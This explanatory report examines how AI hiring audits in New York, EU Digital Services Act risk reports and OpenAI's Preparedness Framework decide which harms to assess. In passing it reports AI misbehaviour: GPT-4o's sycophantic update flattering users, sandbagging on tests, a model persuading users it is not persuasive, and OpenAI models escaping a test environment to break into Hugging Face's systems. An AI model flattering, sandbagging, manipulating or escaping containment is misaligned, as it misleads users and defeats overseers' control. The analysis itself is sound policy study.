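An employer can avoid the tests if its tool falls outside the law's definition. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rule, a tool does so if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives 40 per cent of the weight to a software score and 30 per cent each to experience and an interview needs an audit, but one that uses the same software and weights all three equally does not. The drafters wrote that they had changed the definition "to ensure greater focus", and it does spare employers from auditing tools that barely affect their decisions. But each employer decides for itself whether its tool meets the definition, and outsiders cannot see the weights.

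To find out how employers were responding, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. Their searches, together with follow-up checks, turned up 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

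The low figure does not measure how many employers broke the law. An employer without an audit may use no such tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that the law does not cover its tool. It may have posted the audit where nobody could find it. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation. When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in the city.

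Some employers may have had an audit and kept it private. Auditors told another group of researchers about clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two areas. Employers have a clear financial motive to hide bad results, since the city's fines come to at most $547,500 a year, while a published low ratio could help someone win a much larger discrimination claim. Hiding a bad result for this reason would be strategic omission. But the auditors' accounts do not establish any particular client's reasons, and the employer that removed its report may simply have stopped using the tool. The researchers accept that their data cannot prove selective publication.

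Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 published ratios were below 0.8, whereas Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio that low in 53 per cent of audits. These results are more compatible than they seem, because the first study had about 30 ratios per report. If each ratio has a 2.3 per cent chance of being below 0.8, about half of all reports will contain at least one.

Missing data is a bigger problem for both studies. In 83 per cent of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. If all the unknown applicants belonged to whichever group was being tested, 70 per cent of the ratios could fall below 0.8. That assumption is extreme, but 28 per cent could still fall below 0.8 if the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest.

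### Weak enforcement and a new study

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city checked the audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The city relied on complaints to find violations, but when the Comptroller's staff called its helpline to complain, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the right department.

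All 32 companies were on the list because they had already published audits, so the check could reveal a bad audit but not a missing one. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written by Timko and Schmidt for DCI, a consultancy that sells these audits, reports that the city accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. The city promised to handle complaints better and check published audits more closely. It declined to look for violations that nobody had complained about, or to investigate why it received so few complaints, citing limited resources. It also said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this offers little reassurance because the city relies on job seekers to report tools they may not know exist.

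New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study and a public report on how such tools affect employees.

### Missing answers and missing documents

Both lists partly achieved what their drafters wanted. Because every auditor in New York calculates roughly the same ratios, Gerchick and colleagues could combine 116 audits into one dataset and see that almost no auditors test for age. In Canada, Das and colleagues could go through the visa assessment question by question and identify what the form had not captured. Both analyses would have been much harder if each assessor had chosen which harms to count.

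Fixed questions only work once an assessment exists. An assessor who wants to avoid an awkward question on a fixed list has to argue that the whole list does not apply. Doing so can remove every harm from consideration at once, and it usually leaves no public record.

To narrow the choice, Wright and colleagues would define the covered tools by purpose, so that any software that scores or ranks job seekers needs an audit, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. They would also have employers file their audits in one public place. A smaller change would require any employer or department that uses such software but claims an exemption to publish its reason, as New York's auditors already must when they leave out a group of 17 women.

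## Large online platforms: risk reports under the EU Digital Services Act

Canada and New York City wrote their questions in advance, but the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services, sets only a few broad headings. The largest platforms must assess risks under these headings every year, and each company picks the specific harms to include. Platforms have published these assessments since late 2024, and the European Commission, which enforces this part of the law, has started to object to what they leave out.

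### Four headings and a duty to look

The duty applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Article 34, in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), requires them to look for any systemic risk that comes from the design or use of the service, or from its "related systems". Every assessment must include four groups of risk:

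- the spread of illegal content
- effects on fundamental rights, such as privacy, free expression and the rights of the child
- effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
- effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious consequences for a person's physical and mental well-being

For the last three groups, the company must consider "any actual or foreseeable negative effects", so it cannot wait for harm to occur. The DSA does not define "systemic risk", but the EU's later AI Act uses the term for risks from the most capable general-purpose AI models.

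A platform must cover every risk category in the Act, but it can discuss very few harms within each one. "Mental well-being" could include lost sleep, poor body image, loneliness and compulsive scrolling, yet a company that discusses only bullying has still written something about that category.

The fourth group also has an inclusion test, because the consequences for a person's well-being must be "serious". Suppose a video feed makes each of 45 million users lose 15 minutes of sleep a night. Few would call that serious, yet together they lose more than 11 million hours a night. The DSA's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs printed before the articles, support a broader reading. They suggest considering whether a risk could affect a large number of people, and mention interface design that may encourage behavioural addictions. But recitals only guide interpretation and don't create duties.

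Companies must carry out the assessment at least once a year, and also before launching any feature "likely to have a critical impact" on the risks. The second requirement is awkward to apply because a company has to judge a feature's likely impact to find out whether it must assess the feature.

Article 35 then requires companies to take effective measures against the risks they identify, which gives them a reason to leave a risk out or rate it low. For example, a platform that lists compulsive use has to do something about the features that keep people watching, even though it earns advertising revenue from the time they spend.

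An independent auditor checks each company's compliance once a year and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. The company chooses and pays the auditor. It must publish its risk assessment and the audit within three months of receiving the audit report, but it may remove confidential information first.

### Three rounds of reports

Nineteen of the 25 designated services published their first assessments between 22 November and 4 December 2024, according to the DSA Observatory's *DSA risk assessment reports*. The earliest assessments had been due in August 2023, so readers could wait 15 months to see which risks a company had considered. By then, some companies had moved on to their second assessment and published that one, which made the reports harder to compare.

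The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) called this first round an important step forward, because major platforms had never reported on how their services might contribute to harms such as problematic overuse. Some platforms did name slow harms. YouTube considered whether its design could contribute to behavioural addiction in children, and pointed to its screen-time limits and similar tools. In a separate commentary, the institute noted that YouTube did not say whether those tools reduced the risk.

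The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group's *Initial Analysis on the First Round of Risk Assessments Reports* (2025) criticised companies for concentrating on what users post and paying too little attention to the design of their platforms. The group, whose members include Mozilla and Access Now, concluded that the reports did not properly assess "actual harms and foreseeable negative effects", as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. These organisations campaign for stricter regulation, and they could read only the published versions, while companies may have given the Commission unpublished evidence. However, the Commission, which has access to internal data, later made much the same complaint about TikTok and Meta.

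The Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) and the European Partnership for Democracy compared the second round of reports, from November 2025, with the first and found no relevant progress. Arning, summarising the work for Liberties, objected in particular to the platforms' narrow idea of civic discourse. Critics also have to choose which harms to examine. ECNL (2026), a European non-profit that works on civic freedoms, reviewed three rounds of assessments but looked at only five platforms and concentrated on fundamental rights. Companies and campaign groups could all miss a harm that none of them specialises in.

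Some new harms appeared in the third round of reports, which companies are still publishing. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that Google had added risks from people using AI when thinking about suicide, and from unhealthy relationships with chatbots. Snapchat added the recruitment of children into crime, and access by children under 13. These additions didn't require an amendment to the DSA, whereas New York's auditors will probably keep ignoring age until the rules change. The companies did have some help from the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors, and most now compare their practices with these.

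The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, also publishes a yearly list of the most prominent and recurrent risks. Its first report included users' susceptibility to the addictive side of social media, according to a summary by the Polish regulator UKE, *First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks*. But the Board covered only risks that had already materialised. The academic paper *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) argues that this weakens a law meant to anticipate harm. This omission could also mislead a company that used the Board's report as a checklist, because companies must also assess foreseeable harms that have not happened yet.

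Auditors sometimes disagree with the companies that pay them. Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and create privacy risks for adults. Because Pornhub had put this reasoning in writing, its auditor, FTI Consulting, could assess it. Scott and Jahangir report that FTI rejected the reasoning and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running.

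### One rating for several harms

In its 2025 assessment, TikTok named a slow harm, one that no single video causes, but avoided analysing it. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines how TikTok dealt with "Concentrated Content", its term for a run of similar videos. TikTok accepted that such a run could affect users' well-being even if every video in it complied with the rules.

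TikTok then placed it in a category called "Online Engagement Risks", alongside extended use, social comparison and dangerous online challenges, and gave the whole category one set of ratings. It rated severity as medium-high, probability as likely, and overall risk as medium-high before safeguards and medium after them. A teenager can die attempting a challenge in an afternoon, while the effects of watching sad videos may take months to appear. Readers cannot tell from the combined ratings how serious TikTok thought either risk was.

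The evidence for the lower rating after safeguards has the same problem. TikTok uses what it calls dispersion models, which are meant to keep the feed from recommending one similar video after another. But to support the rating, it cited how many videos it had removed for breaking its policies on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that removals don't measure repetition, because the videos TikTok disperses are ones it allows. If a user's next 100 recommendations include 40 permitted videos about loneliness, the user would still see all 40 even if TikTok removed every prohibited video.

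TikTok could measure this directly. It could take users who have just watched one video about loneliness, switch dispersion on for half of them, and count how many of each user's next 100 recommendations have the same theme. Isola found little information of this kind in the assessment. TikTok also did not disclose how much repetition it tolerates, and said only that it adjusts its tolerance "based on the latest information".

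TikTok counts people as minors if they declare an age between 13 and 17, so a 12-year-old who enters a false birth date can be counted as an adult. For adults, TikTok attributed the risk to "the way some Adult Users use the Platform", which draws attention away from its own recommendations.

### What the Commission has found so far

The Commission can open proceedings, which means only that it is investigating. It may then issue preliminary findings, and the company can inspect the file and reply before any final decision. A final decision can bring a fine of up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok's parent, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for revenue of as much as $186 billion in 2025. The maximum fine on that revenue would be about $11 billion.

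| Subject | Formal step | Has the Commission found a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards in TikTok Lite | Binding commitments, August 2024 | No, it closed the case without deciding |
| Illegal products on Temu | Decision, May 2026 | Yes |
| Addictive design of TikTok | Preliminary findings, February 2026 | Provisionally |
| Children under 13 on Facebook and Instagram | Preliminary findings, April 2026 | Provisionally |
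| Addictive design of Facebook and Instagram | Preliminary findings, July 2026 | Provisionally |
| "Rabbit holes" on TikTok | Preliminary findings, November 2026 | Provisionally |
| Grok on X | Proceedings opened, January 2026 | Not yet |

### Addictive design

In February 2026 the European Commission provisionally found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations could harm its users. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the company had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and said it would challenge them.

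The July preliminary findings against Meta are similar. In *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), the European Commission alleges that Meta did not consider features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, and disregarded "available information" about minors' use at night. The Commission had already criticised Meta's assessment concerning children under 13 in April. Sarah K (2026), in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, an article for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, quotes it as calling that assessment "incomplete and arbitrary". According to the Commission, Meta had not properly considered outside evidence about how many young children use its services.

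A platform can easily record when somebody opens the app and how long they stay, and platforms already use such records to improve their recommendations. Companies can often fairly say that they left out a slow harm because they could not measure it, but that excuse is weak here. If the Commission is right, these companies had the data and left it out of the assessment.

That would establish knowledge, or something close to it, but not motive. Both companies had a reason not to examine compulsive use, since more time on the app means more advertising revenue. But the Commission has not published anything like the Boeing minutes, in which employees gave cost as a reason for their choice of words. It obtained internal documents from both companies, and a final decision may reveal more. For now, the evidence is also consistent with a compliance team that saw harmful posts as its job and left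 feed design to somebody else.

The companies could reasonably object that night-time use is not itself an injury. A teenager may be up late because of the school holidays, and unhappy people may scroll more because they are unhappy. This is a good reason to publish the figures with that caveat, but not to leave them out. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) raises a legal objection, describing the legal basis of the Meta findings as contestable, and sees the announcement as largely strategic and symbolic. The Commission wants Meta to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, which is a large demand to base on a general duty to reduce risk.

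In November the Commission added the "rabbit hole" findings against TikTok. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes repeated exposure to videos about sadness, isolation or body image. TikTok had already listed this harm, then rated it together with dangerous challenges. The dispute is now about whether TikTok did enough work on the harm after listing it, rather than whether it belongs on the list.

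### What a test purchase can reveal

The Commission has gone furthest with Temu, an online marketplace, which it fined €200 million in May 2026 over its 2024 risk assessment. The assessment covered the sale of illegal products, as required under the first of the four headings. But the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) faults the company for relying on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own site. Temu had also not properly assessed whether its recommendations, or the influencers who promote its products, could spread illegal goods further.

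An independent organisation had bought products from Temu for the Commission and tested them. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many of the baby toys contained too much of a dangerous chemical or had parts that could choke a child. The Commission could therefore show that Temu had seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal goods.

An investigator can buy a charger and find it unsafe, but would learn little about compulsive use from opening TikTok once. The evidence is in months of records from many users, which the company holds. This may help to explain why the Commission has already fined Temu over unsafe products, while its case against Meta, opened more than five months earlier, is still at the preliminary stage.

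*EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported that the Commission accepted Temu's corrective plan in October. Temu promised to analyse the risks of its own platform, with "reliable metrics" to show whether its measures work. It has four months to produce an interim assessment.

### TikTok Lite

The TikTok Lite and Grok cases both concern what a company must assess before it launches a feature. TikTok released Lite, a smaller version of its app, in France and Spain in April 2024. Users could earn points by watching videos, liking them and inviting friends, and exchange the points for rewards such as shopping vouchers. The Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to provide the risk assessment it should have carried out before the launch, and TikTok missed the deadline.

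On 22 April the Commission opened proceedings and threatened to suspend the rewards. It suspected that TikTok had launched them without first assessing the risk of addiction, particularly for children. TikTok replied that the rewards were not available to anyone under 18 and that it had put a daily limit on the video-watching tasks. Two days later it suspended the programme voluntarily. In August it promised to withdraw the rewards from the EU permanently and not to replace them with anything similar, and the Commission made those promises legally binding.

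The case took 105 days, which is very quick for this kind of enforcement, and it ended the programme before many people could develop a habit. But because the case ended in commitments, the Commission never decided whether TikTok had broken the law, so other companies did not learn how large a feature's likely effect must be before they have to assess it in advance. TikTok's defence also shows that the measure a company chooses affects how serious a risk looks. A daily limit makes each day's viewing look modest, but someone who returns every day to collect a reward may be forming the habit that worried the Commission.

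### Grok

Grok is a chatbot built into the social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, people used it to undress real people in photographs, including children, and the pictures spread on X. On 26 January, the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced proceedings to examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features to its service in the EU. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission opened formal investigation into X's compliance* describes the central issue as whether X assessed and reduced those risks before deploying the features.

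In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, the legal scholar Vergnolle (2026) studied three of X's annual reports and found that none mentioned or assessed Grok as a potential risk. She argues that X should have included it, because each of Grok's three versions is either part of X or one of the "related systems" that Article 34 covers. The Commission has not yet ruled on this. X might argue that at least one version is a separate product with the same owner.

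This is a scope boundary, like the one around the oil wells at Horse Hill. The Horse Hill developer published its boundary and its reasons, but according to Vergnolle, X published neither. X's staff must have known that Grok existed, since users could summon it in any conversation on the site, but that does not show that anyone foresaw this particular misuse and decided to keep quiet about it.

The reports did cover child sexual abuse material in general. X called it a "highly adversarial area" but concluded that its controls were managing the problem, and rated the spread of such material a "low risk item". Most of its discussion of minors was about checking users' ages and deciding what they could see. These measures do little for a child whose photograph somebody else uploads, and who may never have had an account. Vergnolle cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate,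 extrapolated from a sample, of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. Even a small fraction of that number would be hard to reconcile with a low rating.

Shortly before the proceedings opened, X announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. The announcement responded to the harm but did not explain why the earlier reports had left Grok out. In its 2026 assessment, X accepted that AI features can make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce, but Scott and Jahangir found that it treated this mostly as a problem with images made elsewhere. X had added the harm to its list but still said little about its own part in causing it. The investigation was still open on 3 December 2026.

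### ChatGPT joins the list of services

Until 2026, the DSA's risk duty reached chatbots only through the larger services that contained them, such as X. On 31 August, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot with this status. OpenAI had declared that ChatGPT had at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, reported that OpenAI had until the end of November to comply, but the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives four months from notification, which means January 2027.

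OpenAI will then have to assess the same four groups of risk as other designated services, including effects on mental well-being. Because ChatGPT is labelled a "search engine", OpenAI has some room to choose what its assessment covers. People use ChatGPT to look things up, but some also talk to it for months about their troubles. An assessment of only the quality of search results would miss any effects of those conversations on users. Article 34 covers the functioning of the whole service, so the Commission would have good grounds to object.

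## OpenAI's five criteria and the removal of persuasion

OpenAI will soon have to assess ChatGPT's effects on mental well-being because European lawmakers put that harm on a list. The company also keeps its own list in its frontier safety framework, the policy an AI developer publishes on the severe risks it tests its most capable models for. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from that list. It published five criteria for choosing which risks to track but did not say which of them persuasion did not meet.

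### The 2023 list

In December 2023, OpenAI introduced a trial version of its Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023). The framework tracked four categories of catastrophic risk: cybersecurity, model autonomy, persuasion, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Persuasion meant a model's ability to change people's beliefs or get them to act. The concern was mainly about cost, because a good doorstep conversation or a polished podcast takes a lot of human work, while a model that can match them can produce more for almost nothing.

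Each category had four levels. OpenAI rated each model before and after adding safeguards, and the second rating determined what the company could do with the model.

| Level | How persuasive the model is | What OpenAI could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Release it |
| Medium | Like a typical newspaper opinion piece | Release it |
| High | Like a person who can change opinion across a whole country | Develop it further, but not release it |
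| Critical | Able to make almost anyone act against their own interests | Neither |

OpenAI's list was mixed because OpenAI named four categories but described them as "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised a continual search for "unknown unknowns", meaning catastrophic risks that nobody had identified yet.

OpenAI used the persuasion scale to rate GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-4.5, which it released in 2024 and early 2025. It rated all three "medium", one level below the point at which it could not release them. In one test, human judges compared a model's arguments with those of people on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. OpenAI placed o1 between the 80th and 90th percentile of the human writers. In another test, a model played a con artist and tried to talk a second model into handing over money.

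### Five conditions for tracking a risk

Version 2 came out on 15 April 2025. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means AI that speeds up AI research. A capability becomes a "Tracked Category" only if it creates a risk that meets all five criteria:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
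- **Measurable:** OpenAI can test for capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** There is a believable scenario in which the harm is severe.
- **Net new:** Nobody could achieve the outcome at the same scale or cost, or with the same kind of attacker, using the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** Once the outcome occurs, people feel the severe harm immediately, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

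Severe harm means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injury, or that the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars.

OpenAI credits Meta with helping to inspire the criteria. Meta's framework, published two months earlier, had four: plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI changed "catastrophic" to "severe" and added "measurable".

OpenAI also created a second list of "Research Categories", for capabilities that do not meet the five criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. It moved nuclear and radiological threats there, along with sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. Persuasion is on neither list. OpenAI counted deception and social engineering as persuasion in 2023, but now mentions them under two Research Categories, deception under "Undermining Safeguards" and social engineering under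 "Long-range Autonomy".

OpenAI also dropped the explicit search for unknown unknowns, which the first version of the framework had made someone's job. It instead promises to review its categories periodically, or when it learns something significant. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that this means waiting until a risk becomes known.

### Applying the criteria to persuasion and emotional dependence

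Mass persuasion and emotional dependence on a chatbot show how the criteria work in practice. In mass persuasion, somebody uses a model to manipulate large numbers of people. The 2023 framework did not list emotional dependence.

Persuasive models and emotional reliance on chatbots could both plausibly cause harm. OpenAI itself had described how a highly persuasive model could affect elections or extract secrets. Someone who depends on a chatbot for comfort might withdraw from friends or put off treatment, even if nobody knows how many users do.

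Persuasion and dependence can both be measured to some extent, but perhaps not in the way OpenAI's criterion requires, which is by testing what a model can do. A model that wins arguments on a forum may still fail to swing an election, because voters hear from many sides and may ignore its messages. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a study of almost 1,000 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, but they chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use and not the reverse. The study did measure dependence, but only by following people for a month, and tests of a model's capabilities are much quicker to run before a release.

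OpenAI measures severity by deaths, grave injuries and dollars lost, so a stolen election would not qualify unless it led to one of these. This may be the simplest explanation for why persuasion failed the severity criterion. Harm spread across many people can qualify, because the definition sets no minimum per person and does not require a single incident. If a billion people each lost $200 to AI-written scams, the total would be $200 billion.

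Emotional dependence could reach the threshold in the same way. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of its 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. If one in 200 of them eventually suffered a grave injury as a result, that would be 6,000 people. Nobody knows the true proportion, and signs of attachment in a conversation are not a diagnosis. OpenAI also doesn't say whether a mental illness can count as a grave injury.

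OpenAI's wording takes cost and scale into account, so a harm can count as new even if earlier forms of it existed. Propaganda is ancient, and people were already growing attached to simpler chatbots in 2021. But a campaign that wanted a million half-hour conversations with voters that year would have paid $7.5 million in wages at $15 an hour. If a chatbot can hold each conversation for five cents, the bill is $50,000. Mass persuasion therefore qualifies as new fairly easily on cost, and dependence has a reasonable case on scale.

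### Does "or irremediable" let in slow harms?

A slow harm can't be instantaneous, so it can qualify only as irremediable. OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement as a "potentially irremediable" risk because people might lose control of the process, even though it can happen gradually. For example, one sign that a model has reached the Critical level is that AI research runs five times as fast as in 2024 for several months.

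Ordinary slow harms are less likely to meet the criterion, and whether they do depends on what it means to remedy them. Suppose a chatbot makes 10,000 people seriously ill over five years. The company could change the chatbot at any point but could not give those people back the years they had lost. If a remedy only has to stop further harm, almost any harm from a product that its maker can withdraw is remediable. But if it has to undo the harm already done, every death is irremediable and the criterion excludes very little. OpenAI's wording fits the first meaning better, because the test is whether severe harm is "inevitable".

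That meaning excludes slow harms that somebody could stop, even if nobody is watching for them. The tannery that polluted the Cambridge borehole could have stopped spilling solvent at any time, but nobody knew there was a reason to. A remedy is feasible only if people notice the harm in time. An assessor who excludes a slow harm because it is remediable may therefore make it harder to remedy, since people are less likely to notice a harm that nobody tests for.

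Mowshowitz accepts part of the reasoning behind the fifth criterion, since society can often deal with a harm after it starts. But he objects that persuasion could destroy people's will to fix the harm. People manipulated by a model might not want to undo the effects, and a sufficiently persuasive model could convince its users that it was not very persuasive. He thinks this problem would begin well below OpenAI's old Critical level, but that is a prediction about future models.

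GPT-4o is a mild example of users' attachment slowing a remedy without preventing it. When OpenAI replaced the model in August 2025, some users protested that they had lost a companion, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

### Where persuasion went, and who objected

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three ways the company would deal with persuasion outside the framework: the Model Spec (its guide to how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations. In the framework itself, OpenAI argued that many problems with AI persuasion need society-wide solutions, and pointed to its work on standards for labelling the origin of digital content and its support for related state laws.

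The company then wrote that the framework covers risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". The mention of severe harm suggests that persuasion failed the third criterion. But OpenAI had included persuasion in 2023, when it defined catastrophic risk in much the same way, as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severe harm or death for many people. The fifth criterion was the only technical ground Mowshowitz could find for removing persuasion. Measurability is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because OpenAI created the Research Categories partly for risks it could not yet measure rigorously.

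The best defence of the change came from an anonymous AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, quoted in Goldman and Kahn's Fortune article *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). He thought it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through the terms of service. He said the risk is hard to test for before release and more amorphous than that of a chemical attack or a cyberattack. Persuasion can also do good. Goldman and Kahn mention research from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories.

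Their article also quotes several critics. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at the Brookings Institution, said the decision "ignores context", because persuasion may be far more dangerous to children or to people under authoritarian governments. Oren Etzioni, who founded a non-profit that fights manipulated media, wondered whether OpenAI was simply motivated by revenue. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might downgrade particular risks just as their models were getting closer to posing them.

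The change also affects when OpenAI acts, and against whom. For a tracked risk, staff test a model before release, a group of internal safety leaders reviews the results, and the company publishes its findings. Under the misuse rules, OpenAI looks for offenders after release. This approach suits influence operations, where someone is breaking the rules, but it does much less to address emotional dependence, because a lonely person who talks to ChatGPT every night isn't breaking any.

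### The flattering update

Ten days after publishing version 2, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with them too readily, praised bad ideas, and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later and explained the mistake in a blog post in early May.

OpenAI had combined several changes in the update, including one that trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but the company thought that together they had probably made the model sycophantic. The results of its usual tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test that specifically tracked sycophancy before release, and it decided to trust the favourable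 results over the testers' doubts.

Keeping the old persuasion tests would probably not have helped OpenAI detect the sycophancy problem, because they measured whether a model could change somebody's mind, and a sycophantic model tells people that they are already right. The rest of the framework would not have helped either. Under OpenAI's rules, an incremental update needs testing if it brings an unexpectedly large increase in capability or makes earlier safety reports out of date, and a change of personality does not obviously do either.

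The sycophancy episode offers some support for the fifth criterion, because OpenAI noticed the harm and reversed it within days. But sycophancy was easy to notice because users could post screenshots of absurd praise. If a user gradually stopped seeing friends, the harm would be harder to notice because no similar screenshot would show it.

### Tests for emotional reliance

OpenAI started testing for emotional dependence later that year, outside the Preparedness Framework. In October 2025 it published the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, a supplement to its GPT-5 safety report, with new tests for emotional reliance and mental health. The addendum compared the August version of ChatGPT's default model with a 3 October update. More than 170 mental health experts had helped with the update. OpenAI said that the update cut undesirable responses by 65 to 80 per cent, and that it would include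 emotional reliance in its standard safety tests for future models.

By September 2026, emotional reliance was one of six areas in which OpenAI tested how its models treat users under 18. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra did better than its predecessor in all six. OpenAI trains the model not to present itself to teenagers as a substitute for real relationships, and not to encourage dependence in users of any age.

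These tests weaken the claim that OpenAI ignores whatever its framework leaves out. But they check only the model's replies, not what happens to the user. A grader reads a difficult conversation and decides whether the answer breaks OpenAI's policy. A user could become dependent over a year of nightly conversations in which every answer is acceptable, and the tests would not show it. To detect this, OpenAI would have to follow users over time, as it did for four weeks in the MIT study.

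In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had designed GPT-4o to foster psychological dependence. OpenAI denied causing his death. A lawsuit like this can establish what happened to one person, but it can't show whether dependence meets OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, which is thousands of people.

### Manipulation returns in another document

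In May 2026 OpenAI again listed a form of persuasion as a risk. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with new rules in California and the European Union, names "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks. The definition covers election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate the public, but doesn't mention emotional dependence.

OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and loss of control, and divides each risk into tiers, but it does neither for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" because the subject is so new as a systemic risk, and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The argument for monitoring is reasonable, but the claim of newness is odd because OpenAI had defined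 four levels of persuasion in 2023 and rated models on them in 2024 and early 2025.

This document did not replace the older Preparedness Framework. When OpenAI (2026) announced the new document, it called the framework "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. Three months later, on 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework. By then, OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The company had also found that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

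OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the revised framework would combine its work on monitoring, alignment and security during training and deployment, but it did not mention the five criteria or persuasion. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published two weeks later, still linked to the April 2025 version. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described isolated test environments, alignment tests and monitoring. OpenAI does not appear to have published the revised framework by early December 2026, so the five criteria probably still apply.

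OpenAI may also have changed who does the work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, writes that the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, but that OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety. Those are the three Tracked Categories. In both accounts, the work is divided by subject, so a risk outside these three categories could easily have nobody responsible for it.

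### Strategy or priority-setting?

OpenAI had been testing for persuasion, so it knew about the risk when it removed it. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI removed persuasion because tracking it would have been burdensome.

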